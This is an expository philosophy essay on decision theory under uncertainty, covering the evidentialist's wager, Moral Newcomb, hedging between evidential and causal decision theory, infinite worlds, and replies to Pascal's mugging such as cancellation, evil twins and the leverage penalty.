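Imagine one world where everyone spins the wheel and another where everyone saves one person for certain. In a region with 10,000 agents, the spinners save 270 more people on average, but the difference typically varies from that average by about 616. With 10 million agents, they save about 270,000 more on average, and the typical variation is about 19,500. By the strong law of large numbers, there is a probability of 1 that, as the region grows, the spinners' total will eventually become higher and stay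 higher. Expansionism therefore implies that spinning is certain to produce the better world, which even an extremely cautious person should prefer. If the two options have equal expected value, the totals keep overtaking each other and Expansionism usually doesn't rank the worlds.

Expansionism is only one possible way to compare infinite worlds. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* describes a further problem for theories that add up value across such worlds: modern physics has no absolute measure of how distant in time an event is.

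### If the universe may be finite

Let s be your probability that there are infinitely many agents like you. If there are, the option with the higher expected value will turn out infinitely better, because its lead grows without limit. If there are not, it may turn out worse, but only by a finite amount. Wilkinson thinks that s should be fairly high, perhaps above one half, and that even 0.01 or 0.001 is enough to make an evidential decision theorist risk-neutral.

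Wilkinson concedes that someone could resist by putting a ceiling on utility. If the ceiling is 5,000 units and s is below about one in 5,000, you should refuse a gamble that would lower your expected utility in a finite universe by one unit. You could also resist with a risk function for which r(s) = 0, which amounts to discounting the probability of an infinite universe. Wilkinson credits Buchak with suggesting that a risk function might work this way. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes Buchak's theory as requiring r to be continuous and strictly increasing, which would rule out r(s) = 0.

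Wilkinson regards both kinds of resistance as extreme. That seems right if s is one half, since few people would ignore an even chance of an infinite gain. If s is tiny, however, the argument works only for someone who already thinks that a tiny chance of an infinite gain outweighs a likely finite loss. A critic of fanaticism denies this, so Wilkinson's argument gives her no reason to change her mind.

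### When every gamble depends on the same fact

Having more agents reduces risk only if their results are sufficiently independent. Wilkinson considers a rescue method with an even chance of saving three people. If it works for you, that may be evidence that it works for others. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein proved that the average result still approaches the expected value if the variance of each result is bounded and the correlation between results fades to zero as the agents get further apart. Wilkinson thinks the correlation does fade, because a successful rescue here is very little evidence about whether a rescue in a remote galaxy will succeed.

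A commenter on the paper objects that some causes are the same everywhere. Results might depend on what a mind needs to be conscious, how hard AI is to align, or whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). An infinite universe should also contain infinitely many near-copies of you in nearly the same situation. The commenter adds that it isn't enough for other agents' results to be uncorrelated with yours. If their results are all identical, the average is as uncertain as any one of them, even if yours is independent.

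Suppose the one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people depends entirely on whether one theory of consciousness is true. Then either all trillion agents succeed or none do. The average number saved per agent still has an expected value of 2, but its standard deviation is 2,000, the same as for one agent acting alone.

Real gambles probably involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the method can work anywhere, and if it can, each agent has a separate one-in-1,000 chance of success. With enough agents, the separate chances average out, leaving a one-in-1,000 chance that the agents save about 2,000 people each on average. Otherwise they save nobody. This gamble is less extreme than the original, but someone with square-root utility or r(p) = p² would still turn it down in favour of saving one person each. Infinitely many agents wouldn't change this,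 because playing safe has a 99.9% chance of producing the better world.

The commenter suggests applying the law of large numbers separately to each possible state of the shared facts, then combining the results. An option that does best in one state may do very badly in another, so the option with the highest expected value need not be the best choice. The commenter accepts that the argument still gives some reason to be less risk-averse, but the strength of that reason may depend on the decision.

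Some of the long shots that critics of fanaticism find most absurd seem to depend heavily on shared facts. A donor who funds research into positronium computers is betting partly on the structure of the universe, and every other such donor in that universe is making the same bet. Voting suits Wilkinson's argument better. Your vote probably won't decide an election, but if enough similar agents vote in enough separate elections, some of them will probably decide one.

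Bernstein's condition on variance may fail too. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that an act may have no well-defined expected value once we include the very distant future. In Wilkinson's model, civilization might spread into isolated clusters, which could found new clusters or die out, and life in them might be good or bad on average. Enormous positive and negative totals are then likely enough that the expected value is undefined. Even a small chance that the model is right makes the expected value of the whole future undefined.

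Adding agents doesn't help in such cases, because the average of many independent trials never settles on a value. Wilkinson points out that a suitable risk-sensitive utility function would make the options comparable again, which could be an argument for the attitude the earlier paper tries to rule out. But he prefers to extend expected value theory by ignoring equal portions of the best and worst possibilities and taking the value the calculation approaches as those portions shrink to zero.

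### Doubt about EDT itself

Even when the results are independent, Wilkinson's argument helps only someone who already accepts EDT. The same doubt about EDT applies to every agent, so adding agents doesn't reduce it. If acausal influence doesn't matter to rational choice, you should compare one spin of the wheel with one life saved, because you don't cause what the other agents do. You then have as much reason to be cautious as before you considered them.

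An evidential decision theorist can therefore use the argument to dismiss some of the risk in an acausal gain, such as the risk that a particular partner doesn't exist or won't follow her choice. But the argument can't justify acting on EDT when EDT is unlikely to be correct, because it assumes that EDT is correct.

The argument can also make acausal gains less attractive. Wilkinson notes that anyone who finds risk neutrality absurd can treat that as a reason to reject EDT. If you are sure that saving one person is better than spinning the wheel, even in an infinite universe, you should become less confident in EDT and lower your estimate of the chance of an acausal gain accordingly.

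## Hedging between decision theories: the evidentialist's wager

The evidentialist's wager is meant for people who mostly don't accept EDT, whereas Wilkinson's argument applies only to people who already do. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues consider someone who wants to do as much good as she can and is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct. They argue that she should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely, because far more is at stake if EDT is correct. MacAskill came up with the central argument, and three of his co-authors, Oesterheld, Treutlein and Carl Shulman, had each discovered it independently.

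In the wager, ε is your credence in EDT, meaning how probable you think it is that EDT is correct. Suppose some work for distant agents costs you C and brings a gain of G if acausal influence matters. You come out ahead by G − C if EDT is correct, and you lose C if CDT is. Weighting each result by your credence gives

ε(G − C) − (1 − ε)C = εG − C,

which is the expected value of an acausal gain from the start of this discussion. The wager thus treats doubt about what is rational in the same way as doubt about whether a partner exists. It works equally well for functional decision theory, so ε should include your credence in every theory that gives weight to acausal influence.

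### Moral Newcomb

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with lives instead of dollars. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if she expected you to take both. The table shows how many lives you save.

| | Cure in both boxes | Cure in box A only |
|---|---|---|
| You take box B only | 10 | 0 |
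| You take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life whatever the predictor did. Under EDT, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 lives, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11, or 1.1 lives. The stakes are therefore 8.8 lives for EDT and one life for CDT.

If your credence in EDT is p and you weight the stakes by your credences, you should take one box when 8.8p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when p is above about 10%. If p is 1%, you should take both boxes, because 0.088 is less than 0.99. EDT's stakes would have to grow more than 11.25 times, to over 99 lives, to reverse this.

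Correlated agents can raise EDT's stakes that far. Suppose other people face similar choices, and your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same. Each person then adds 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088 lives, to the stakes under EDT, but nothing under CDT, because you don't cause their choices. With 1,025 of them, EDT's stakes are exactly 99 lives and the two options tie. With one more, you should take one box, even though you are 99% sure that CDT is correct.

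In general, if your choice shifts the probability for each of N other agents by c, you should take one box when

p × 8.8 × (1 + cN) > 1 − p.

The next table applies this to smaller credences, keeping c at 1%. The last row uses the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

| Credence in EDT | Stakes EDT needs | Increase from 8.8 lives | Other agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
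| 1 in 100 | 99 lives | 11.25 times | 1,025 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 lives | about 1,100 times | about 114,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 lives | about 114,000 times | about 11 million |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion lives | about 1.1 quadrillion times | about 114 quadrillion |

These agents could be future people on Earth rather than inhabitants of distant galaxies. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by Bostrom that Earth could sustain 10 quadrillion more human lives of normal length. Eleven million is about one in 900 million of them. The last row requires more agents than Earth could ever hold, but Bostrom also estimates 10³⁴ years of life if humanity spreads into space, and 10⁵⁴ if life becomes mostly digital.

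Nobody has measured the 1% correlation. If it were one in a million, every number in the last column would be 10,000 times larger, so a 1% credence in EDT would require about 10 million agents instead of 1,025. The number of future people who will face choices on which the two theories disagree is also a guess. The paper says that people can reasonably disagree about such numbers but describes its own as conservative.

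The wager requires you to care about the people the other agents save. If you wanted only to enrich yourself, other people's winnings wouldn't raise your stakes. The wager also doesn't show that EDT favours ECL. In Moral Newcomb, all the correlated agents save lives, which is what you want, whereas in ECL those who share your goals give something up when they cooperate.

### Why hedge at all?

You hedge between two decision theories by weighing how likely each is to be correct and how much is at stake under it. The paper gives three arguments against the possible objection that you should simply do whatever the correct theory recommends, even if you don't know which theory that is.

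One argument for hedging uses two cases in which the choice matters under only one theory. In the first, box A contains $980,000, and box B contains $1 million if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, foresaw that you would take only box B. Under EDT, both choices are worth $990,000. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $980,000 more. Even if you are 90% confident in EDT, it seems obvious that you should take both, because you lose nothing if EDT is correct and gain a lot if CDT is. In the second case, box A is empty. Taking it makes no difference under CDT, but leaving it is worth $980,000 more under EDT. It seems obvious that you should leave it, even if you are 90% confident in CDT. Neither theory alone explains both judgements, because under each theory there is one case where the choice doesn't matter.

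In these examples, though, the less probable theory only breaks a tie. Someone who ignores tiny chances could let it break ties and still refuse to give up a life for the sake of a theory she considers almost certainly false.

A more powerful argument is that our judgements about Newcomb's problem seem to change with the stakes. Suppose the predictor never errs. The transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a million doses of the cure if she predicted that you would take it alone. Taking both boxes gains you some gum under CDT and loses a million lives under EDT, so it seems right to leave the gum. Now suppose the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains another million and the gum if she predicted that you would take it alone. Taking both boxes saves an extra million lives under CDT and loses you only the gum under EDT, so it seems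 right to take both. Neither theory fits both judgements, because EDT favours taking one box in both cases and CDT favours taking two.

The second case depends on a nearly perfect predictor. If she were right only 99% of the time, taking both boxes would save 1.01 million people in expectation under EDT and taking one would save 990,000, so the two theories would agree on taking both.

MacAskill and colleagues, with other researchers, also ran a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT. This is some evidence that people hedge, but it doesn't show that they weigh stakes in exact proportion to credence, or that they would do so at a credence of one in a million. Nozick noticed the same sensitivity to stakes in 1993, but he thought that both theories had real force and that their weights should measure this force. On his view, the weight you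 give EDT isn't the probability that it is correct, so a small weight would not be a tiny chance that EDT is correct.

Hedging can also help defend CDT. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argued that hedging makes sense of our conflicting intuitions about the smoking lesion and the psychopath button. In the psychopath button case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. CDT seems to recommend pressing, since pressing won't turn him into a psychopath, but that looks like a terrible idea. If Paul is hedging, he can mostly believe CDT and still not press the button, because his life is at stake if EDT is correct. The case is then weaker evidence against CDT. So hedging can make you more confident in CDT and, through the wager, more likely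 to act on EDT.

The remaining argument is about information. Suppose that before you choose in Moral Newcomb, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that identifies the correct decision theory and convinces everyone who reads it. Reading it costs $5, and you will forget the contents once you have chosen. If you should just do what the correct theory recommends, you shouldn't read the book. Under EDT, it is better to take one box without paying for the book, and under CDT, it is better to take both without paying for it. But with lives at stake, it seems reckless not to spend $5 to learn which theory is correct.

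A hedger can explain why the book is worth buying. If her credence in EDT is 1% and she ignores other agents, she will take both boxes unless the book changes her mind. There is a 1% chance that it will, and switching would then be 8.8 lives better, so the book is worth 0.088 lives. At $5, it costs about $57 per life. If her credence were one in a million, it would cost about $570,000.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that the arguments about ties and information show only that some sense of "should" depends on your uncertainty about decision theory. Their case for hedging therefore depends mostly on the argument from stakes, which relies on intuitions about extreme cases.

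### One scale for two theories

Hedging requires a way to compare 8.8 lives under EDT with one life under CDT. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty struggle with such comparisons. For example, someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five may be torn between a theory that counts lives and one that forbids killing. Neither theory provides a unit for measuring what is at stake under the other.

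The comparison is easier for decision theories. If V(O) is the value of an outcome O, the value of an act A is

Σ P(O | A) × V(O) under EDT, and

Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O) under CDT.

P(O | A) is the probability of O given that you do A, and P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that O would happen if you did A. The theories differ in which probability they use, but neither specifies what is valuable, so the paper uses the same V for both. For example, if you are certain that each life saved is equally good, a life counts the same whichever decision theory is correct.

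Some decision theorists instead derive values from a person's preferences. The philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem that does this for both EDT and CDT, starting from conditional preferences, such as preferring a walk if it is sunny to reading indoors if it rains. No one can have the full preferences of both an evidential and a causal decision theorist. But the two agree when the condition can't be false, and those shared preferences are enough to fix a common V.

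Someone might object that this scale unfairly favours EDT. A similar problem arises in hedging between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides the total by the number of people. If you set the scale so that the two theories agree about a world with one person, then giving everyone in a world of a billion people one more unit of welfare matters a billion times as much under the total view as under the average view. A hedger would then almost always follow the total view, and some philosophers consider this a good reason to reject that scale.

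MacAskill and colleagues reply that the stakes are sometimes higher for CDT on their scale, for instance when the only agent whose choices correlate with yours is an evil twin who partly undoes your good work. The scale therefore doesn't guarantee that EDT prevails. But they also think such cases are rare once we count the many people who may live in the future, so a critic can still object that the less probable theory nearly always prevails in practice.

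You could avoid this by rescaling the theories so that each has the same spread of values. If you do this separately for every choice between two options, both theories always have equal stakes, and you follow whichever you think more probable. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers rescaling as a remedy when hedging between moral theories, but rejects it because it makes the stakes irrelevant. In the gum cases, someone who slightly favoured CDT would choose a stick of gum even though, if EDT is correct, this would let a million people die.

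### Doubts about the rule for hedging

To hedge, you need a rule for weighing decision theories, which is itself a kind of decision theory. If you are unsure about EDT and CDT, you should presumably be unsure about this second-order rule too. You then need a third-order rule to weigh the possible second-order rules, and so on without end.

One possible rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you think most probable and ignore the stakes. Under this rule, if you are 99% confident in CDT, you should take both boxes in Moral Newcomb however many correlated agents there are. If you are unsure whether to follow this rule or to hedge, you might try hedging between the two. Suppose there are 10 million agents correlated at 1%, and your credence in EDT is 1%. Hedging then favours one box by about 8,800 lives. If My Favourite Theory favours two boxes by only one life, even a 10% credence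 in hedging is enough to favour one box overall. But a supporter of My Favourite Theory will reply that this assumes stakes should count when you choose between rules, which she denies.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that nobody should be certain that My Favourite Theory is wrong. They call the regress a major challenge and assume, for the sake of their argument, that it has a solution. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, offers a partial one. If the rules at every level measure how much better one act is than another, and meet some other fairly weak conditions, the endless series converges on a definite value for each act. For example, if the rules at one level differ by eight lives on the value of taking one box, and each further level halves the difference, then after ten more levels they differ by less than a hundredth of a life.

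Even with Trammell's result, whether the final values favour one box or two still depends on your credences at each level. The result also doesn't obviously help if one of your rules only ranks acts without measuring how much better one is than another, as My Favourite Theory may do.

You could escape the regress by holding that no rule governs uncertainty about decision theory, which Baker calls a hard externalist view. On this view, you should take one box if EDT is correct and both if CDT is correct, whatever you believe about them. This means giving up hedging, and therefore the wager. It also means that you can do what you should without having any idea why.

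A related problem is what kind of "should" applies to someone who hedges between EDT and CDT. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty often say that the true moral theory determines what you morally should do, and that rationality determines how to act when you don't know which theory is true. EDT and CDT are already theories of rationality, so a hedger can't separate the two questions this way. An altruist could restore the distinction by treating "do good, judged evidentially" and "do good, judged causally" as two moral theories, but that wouldn't cover every choice on which EDT and CDT disagree.

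### Infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite and every possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often, infinitely many exact copies of you face Moral Newcomb. The total number of lives saved is then infinite whichever option they all choose, so EDT might be indifferent between the options, and the wager could fail.

MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by comparing what happens in larger and larger regions around you, much as Wilkinson does. Under a principle from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, one act is better than another if its expected value is higher in every region above some size. Larger regions contain more correlated agents, so the stakes under EDT grow without limit as the region expands, while the stakes under CDT stay at one life. So as long as your credence in EDT is above zero, however low, taking one box has the higher expected value in every region above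 some size.

This version of the wager needs much weaker assumptions about hedging. It works even if you would follow the less probable theory only when its stakes were a trillion times higher than weighting them in proportion to your credences requires, because the stakes in a large enough region would meet that threshold. EDT and CDT don't have to share a value scale, as long as the ratio between their scales is finite. You also don't have to be confident that the universe is infinite. If you thought there was a one-in-1,000 chance of that and a one-in-a-million chance that EDT is correct, the product of those probabilities would still be above zero, so EDT's expected stakes would still grow without limit.

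The weak point is Arntzenius's principle for comparing infinite worlds. Suppose infinitely many agents follow your choice and infinitely many others do the opposite. If most of the agents near you are followers, the principle favours taking one box. Now suppose the universe is rearranged so that the people saved by the others are closer to you than the people saved by the followers. The principle can then favour taking both boxes, although the same people exist with the same welfare. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both.

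You could keep Pareto and reject the comparison by regions. But Amanda Askell has shown that Pareto and some other plausible assumptions imply that many infinite worlds can't be ranked at all. Bostrom's proposal to represent infinite totals with hyperreal numbers, which distinguish between larger and smaller infinities, also supports the wager. The paper therefore concludes only that if you want to avoid widespread gaps in the ranking of infinite worlds, you will probably end up with a view on which the wager succeeds.

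### Is the wager a mugging?

In their abstract, MacAskill and colleagues recommend hedging when your credences in the two theories "are not very different". But their main example uses credences of 99% and 1%, and their argument about infinite worlds works for any credence above zero. Whether the wager resembles Pascal's mugging depends on which of these cases you consider.

About a fifth of the philosophers in the survey that Oesterheld reports favoured taking one box. If your credence in EDT were one in five, you should take one box in Moral Newcomb even without considering other agents, and that chance is too large for this to count as a Pascal's mugging. A credence of 1% is still a hundred times Buffon's threshold for ignoring small chances. A credence of one in a million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but far above Monton's.

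When your credence is that low, the wager has the same structure as the mugger's offer. Adding correlated agents increases the gain if EDT is correct but doesn't make EDT more likely to be correct. There is also no limit to what you might have to give up. Suppose your own box A contains a million doses, while the other agents face the original problem and are as likely as before to make the same choice as you. With a credence of one in a million, the wager implies that you should leave the million doses behind if there are more than about 11 trillion such agents, even though you would be almost certain that you were letting a million people die for no benefit.

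Baker argues that hedging between moral theories runs into the same problem. In his example, you are 99.999% confident in a moderate theory, under which one act is worth 10 and another is worth 5. Under a fanatical theory, which gets the remaining 0.001%, the first act is worth 5 and the second is worth a million. The second act has an expected value of about 15 and the first about 10, so if you hedge, you should follow the theory you almost certainly reject. In the wager, EDT corresponds to the fanatical theory.

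Hedging between decision theories is less open to abuse, though. Baker points out that for any moral theory, there could be another that agrees with it about every choice but makes everything a trillion times as important. A hedger may be unable to rule out all these amplified theories. The wager uses one value scale for all decision theories, so it excludes versions of EDT that simply multiply every value by a trillion. EDT's higher stakes have to come from other agents, and evidence about the universe can raise or lower your estimate of how many there are, whereas the mugger can raise his offer just by naming a bigger number.

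You might also keep your wallet because you know that the mugger is lying, even if you can't give his story a probability of exactly zero. Some philosophers think we may ignore what we know to be false in our calculations. Baker objects that this won't protect a hedger from high-stakes moral theories, because we don't know that all of them are false. We don't seem to know that EDT is false either, since many well-informed people accept it after long debate. This rule would therefore let us dismiss the mugger's story but not the wager.

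Supporters of ECL think the wager is a mugging only for someone almost certain of CDT, and that such certainty is unjustified. Against CDT they cite, among other cases, Arif Ahmed's "betting on the past", in which you must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause you to take Bet 2.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| You take Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
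| You take Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist must take Bet 1, because it is $9 better whether the proposition is true or false, and you can't change the past. But anyone who takes Bet 1 shows that the proposition is false and loses a dollar, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins one. Philosophers dispute whether this is a genuine choice, since the proposition already settles what you will do. It is hard to be 99.9999% sure that CDT has a good answer to every such case, even if this one hardly refutes it.

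A critic could go further and give EDT no credence, arguing that it gives clearly wrong answers in some cases. CDT has awkward cases too, so by that standard it might deserve no credence either. The critic would also have to rule out functional decision theory and every other theory that counts acausal influence, because the wager needs only one of them to have some chance of being correct.

A ceiling on value is a better option for the critic. Baker thinks a ceiling helps little when someone is hedging between moral theories, because some of those theories put no limit on value and the person hedging can't impose one on them. In the wager, you apply the same value scale under EDT and CDT, so a ceiling applies to both. With a ceiling of 5,000 lives, for example, you should take both boxes in Moral Newcomb if your credence in EDT is below about one in 5,000, assuming the one life at stake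 under CDT still counts in full.

But you may be unsure whether value, or your concern for it, should have a ceiling. In Baker's example, capping the values at 100 makes the first act worth about 10 and the second about 5, which gives the moderate verdict. If you hedge between having a ceiling and having none, though, high enough stakes will favour the second act again, much as Beckstead and Thomas found for uncertainty about theories of value. To avoid this, you have to stop hedging at some point, and you need a reason for stopping there that wouldn't equally justify not hedging between EDT and CDT.

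## Replies that dispute the sum: cancellation, penalties and cluelessness

A critic of acausal cooperation can accept expected value, with no minimum probability or maximum value, and still argue that supporters calculate it wrongly. Supporters weigh the expected gain, εG, against the effort, C, but an act that might bring an enormous gain might also bring an enormous loss. The probability ε may also need to shrink as the gain G grows, or it may be impossible to tell whether an act's acausal effects are good or bad on balance. A critic who can establish any of these points can refuse the mugger and ignore distant partners while still taking plane crashes and asteroids seriously.

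### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a warier Pascal, who doesn't give every promise the same probability. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at one in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), which keeps the expected gain below a millionth of a day however large x is. The mugger then introduces his Boss and claims that 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same x days. Averaged over all the promises the mugger might make, Pascal's expected gain is now infinite. He could choose probabilities that fall faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

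A stranger rescues Pascal by asking what might happen if he refuses. Another figure in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the mugger down. This is outlandish, but Pascal thinks it is no less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The two remote rewards cancel, so only the loss of the wallet counts. The mugger had drawn attention to the remote rewards for paying and away from those for refusing. The argument adapts the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager.

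Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal may ignore a tiny chance only if an equally likely and equally valuable possibility on the other side of the choice cancels it. A frivolous drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the risk of harm counts. The chance that the mugger knocks Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is also minute, but stepping back lowers it at every one of those moments, so Pascal should step back.

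One objection is that the mugger has given his word and the other figures haven't. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* points out that people keep their word more often than chance, and another answers that someone who opens with an outrageous, self-serving claim can no longer be presumed to do so. Hiller and Hasan agree with the second commenter. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for someone's money, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger lacks such powers. If such beings were a thousand times less likely than ordinary people to mug anyone, the request would make the mugger's powers about a thousand times less probable.

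This lowers the chance of a reward for paying, but doesn't make it equal to the chance of a reward for refusing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thinks an exact balance is impossible in practice. Even if you first thought the mugger was equally likely to save or kill a vast number of people, hearing him say "save" would make one at least slightly more likely than the other.

Suppose a day's work has a one-in-20,000 chance of an acausal gain and some smaller chance of an equally large loss. The table shows how large the chance of loss must be, as a share of the chance of gain, before the work stops being worthwhile.

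| Possible gain or loss | Expected gain, ignoring the loss | Loss must be at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million days | 100 days | 99% as likely as the gain |
| 200 million days | 10,000 days | 99.99% as likely |
| 2 trillion days | 100 million days | 99.999999% as likely |

The critic doesn't need to show that the loss is exactly as likely as the gain, but she does need a reason to think it is at least as likely. Hiller and Hasan would reply that nobody has to measure these probabilities. Some remote possibilities may be likelier than others, but Pascal has no evidence about which, so he has no reason to expect more from paying than from refusing. They concede that if he did have such a reason, perhaps he should take the offer.

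The reply therefore works best against gains about which you know nothing. In the earlier example, Ana plants a garden in the hope that Ben will carve statues in return. If she knows nothing about Ben's tastes, then for all she knows he is as likely to reward bare soil as a garden, and she has no reason to dig. But even a slight reason to think that a garden is more likely to be rewarded could be enough. With an expected gain of 100 days, she should dig even if a reward for bare soil is 98% as likely as a reward for a garden.

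ECL relies on the tendency of similar reasoners to reach similar conclusions, which is more than a bare possibility. A critic who argues that the possible gains and losses cancel out has to explain why similar reasoners would be just as likely to do the opposite, or why it would be bad if they did the same.

### Evil twins and opposites

MacAskill and colleagues describe a case of the second kind. Box A contains $10,000 for an effective charity. Box B contains $20,000 for the charity if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that you would take only box B. Under EDT, taking only box B is worth $19,800 and taking both is worth $10,200, so the stakes are $9,600. Under CDT, taking both is better by $10,000.

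Suppose your evil twin faces the same choice with amounts half as large, and always chooses as you do. He gives his money to an anti-charity, where each dollar undoes a dollar of your good work. If you take one box, he can expect $9,900, and if you take both, $5,100. Your taking one box is therefore evidence of $4,800 more harm, which cuts EDT's stakes to $4,800. CDT's stakes stay at $10,000, because you don't cause his choice. With enough such twins, EDT recommends taking both boxes.

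| Evil twins with half-sized boxes | Stakes under EDT | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,600 | one box |
| 1 | $4,800 | one box |
| 2 | $0 | either |
| 3 | $4,800 | both boxes |
| 5 | $14,400 | both boxes |

An anti-correlated agent who shares your values has the same effect as an evil twin. If she takes both boxes whenever you take one, your taking one box is evidence that your charity will get less from her. An evil twin who is also anti-correlated has the opposite effect, since he collects less when you take one box.

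MacAskill and colleagues think such agents will rarely make EDT's stakes low, because it would be a striking coincidence if the helpful and harmful effects of so many correlated choices cancelled out. If the harmful effects dominate, EDT will favour taking both boxes, but its stakes will still be higher than CDT's.

This reply moves too quickly, because you can be certain that the population is unbalanced and still have no extra reason to take one box. In Moral Newcomb, each agent correlated with you at 1% adds 0.088 lives to EDT's stakes if she shares your values, and subtracts 0.088 if she has opposite values. If a million such agents divide 60 to 40, the net effect is 17,600 lives either for or against taking one box. If you know the split but have no idea which group is larger, and so think the two outcomes equally likely, they cancel in your calculation and only the original 8.8 lives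 remain.

A slight departure from an even division of belief can change what you should do, though. With a 1% credence in EDT, you need stakes of more than 99 lives to take one box. If you are 51% confident that most of the agents share your values, the stakes are about 361 lives. A confidence of 50.3% is enough to exceed that threshold, as is 50.0003% with a billion agents. Someone who leans equally slightly the other way should take both boxes under both EDT and CDT.

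You might try to settle the question by doing research first. But your evil twins would do the same research, and if it went well, agents with your values would learn that they were the majority while the twins learned that they were the minority. With different evidence, you could infer little about their next choice from yours. You still share the decision to do the research with them, however, so its benefits to agents with your values might be offset by its benefits to the twins. Research may therefore be worth less than it first seems. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that, under certain assumptions, an evidential decision theorist choosing a successor would want that successor to find out whom she was correlated with when she chose, and to benefit those agents. A policy adopted before the evidence arrives could therefore still take account of the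 earlier correlations.

The better answer to an even split is that we already have evidence against it. MacAskill and colleagues argue by induction that you should expect more agents to decide as you do than to decide the opposite way, unless you have a particular reason to think you are special. Evolution supports this, because ways of deciding that help agents get what they want are more likely to survive than their opposites.

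The induction is weaker for values. An agent can be good at reasoning whatever she wants, so natural selection doesn't obviously favour your goals over opposite ones. It may favour some of them, since most evolved creatures might prefer happiness to suffering, even if they wouldn't agree about whether rooms look better red or green. You are also an example of an agent who reasons as you do and has your values. If you began with no idea what share of similar reasoners had your values rather than opposite ones, and could treat yourself as a random draw from them, you should now expect that share to be two thirds. Philosophers dispute whether you can treat yourself that way, and the approach that fits best with EDT may not allow it. Even so, it is hard to find a comparable argument for expecting a majority of evil twins.

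If DiGiovanni is right that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, evil twins would also be less of a worry, but the case for ECL would be weaker. The wager in Moral Newcomb would be stronger, because it depends only on agents who save lives.

### The leverage penalty

The mugger can always promise more. *Pascal's Muggle* discusses one response, the "leverage penalty", under which your probability of being able to affect n people falls at least in proportion to n. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging gives a rough version, with a one-in-10ⁿ chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people. Under this version, when the mugger multiplies his offer by ten, the chance that he can deliver it through you falls to a tenth of what it was, so the expected value stays the same. Unlike probability discounting, the penalty changes your beliefs but not the rule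 for acting on them.

Yudkowsky takes the rationale from the economist Robin Hanson, who observed that few people can be in a unique position to affect many others. Suppose at most 10 people can be responsible for any event, in a strong sense of "responsible", and at most 10 such events can settle any one person's fate. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 deciders, so a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/n chance of deciding the fates of n others.

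Strong evidence can overcome the penalty when n is not too large. Suppose the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far will determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ future lives. Yudkowsky puts the initial probability of being one of those 100 billion at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Yet looking around a room should convince you that you are one, because hardly anyone outside that group would ever see such a room. A lifetime of evidence could not overcome the penalty for a googolplex of lives. A physicist who applied the penalty rigidly would have to reject a simple theory that fitted all her data if it implied that we could have a googolplex of descendants.

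The penalty also leads to odd behaviour. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, and this is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. Your probability rises from one in n to a billion in n, so paying him saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever n is. You therefore hand over five dollars while still almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning a bit suspicious but has no better alternative. He would add a penalty for complexity, because otherwise each possible number of lives could contribute about one expected life, and the total would be infinite.

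The penalty may not reduce the chance of an acausal gain, because its rationale depends on counting causes. If one dictator controls a billion people, a randomly chosen member of that society has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being the dictator. But if a billion similar agents all choose alike, each one's choice is evidence about all the others. Every member of the group has this influence, so you can believe you have it without believing you are specially placed. Hanson's limit of 100 deciders doesn't apply either, since a billion different choices can each be evidence about the same person's fate.

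The return from correlation is also smaller than it first seems. Suppose each of the billion agents can spend a day's work to give strangers two happy days. Under EDT, your working is evidence of two billion happy days, but also of a billion days of work. If you care about the other agents' time as much as your own, the return is still two happy days per day of work, whereas the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion for a single wallet. A larger group raises EDT's stakes relative to CDT's, as the wager requires, but it doesn't make each day of work more productive.

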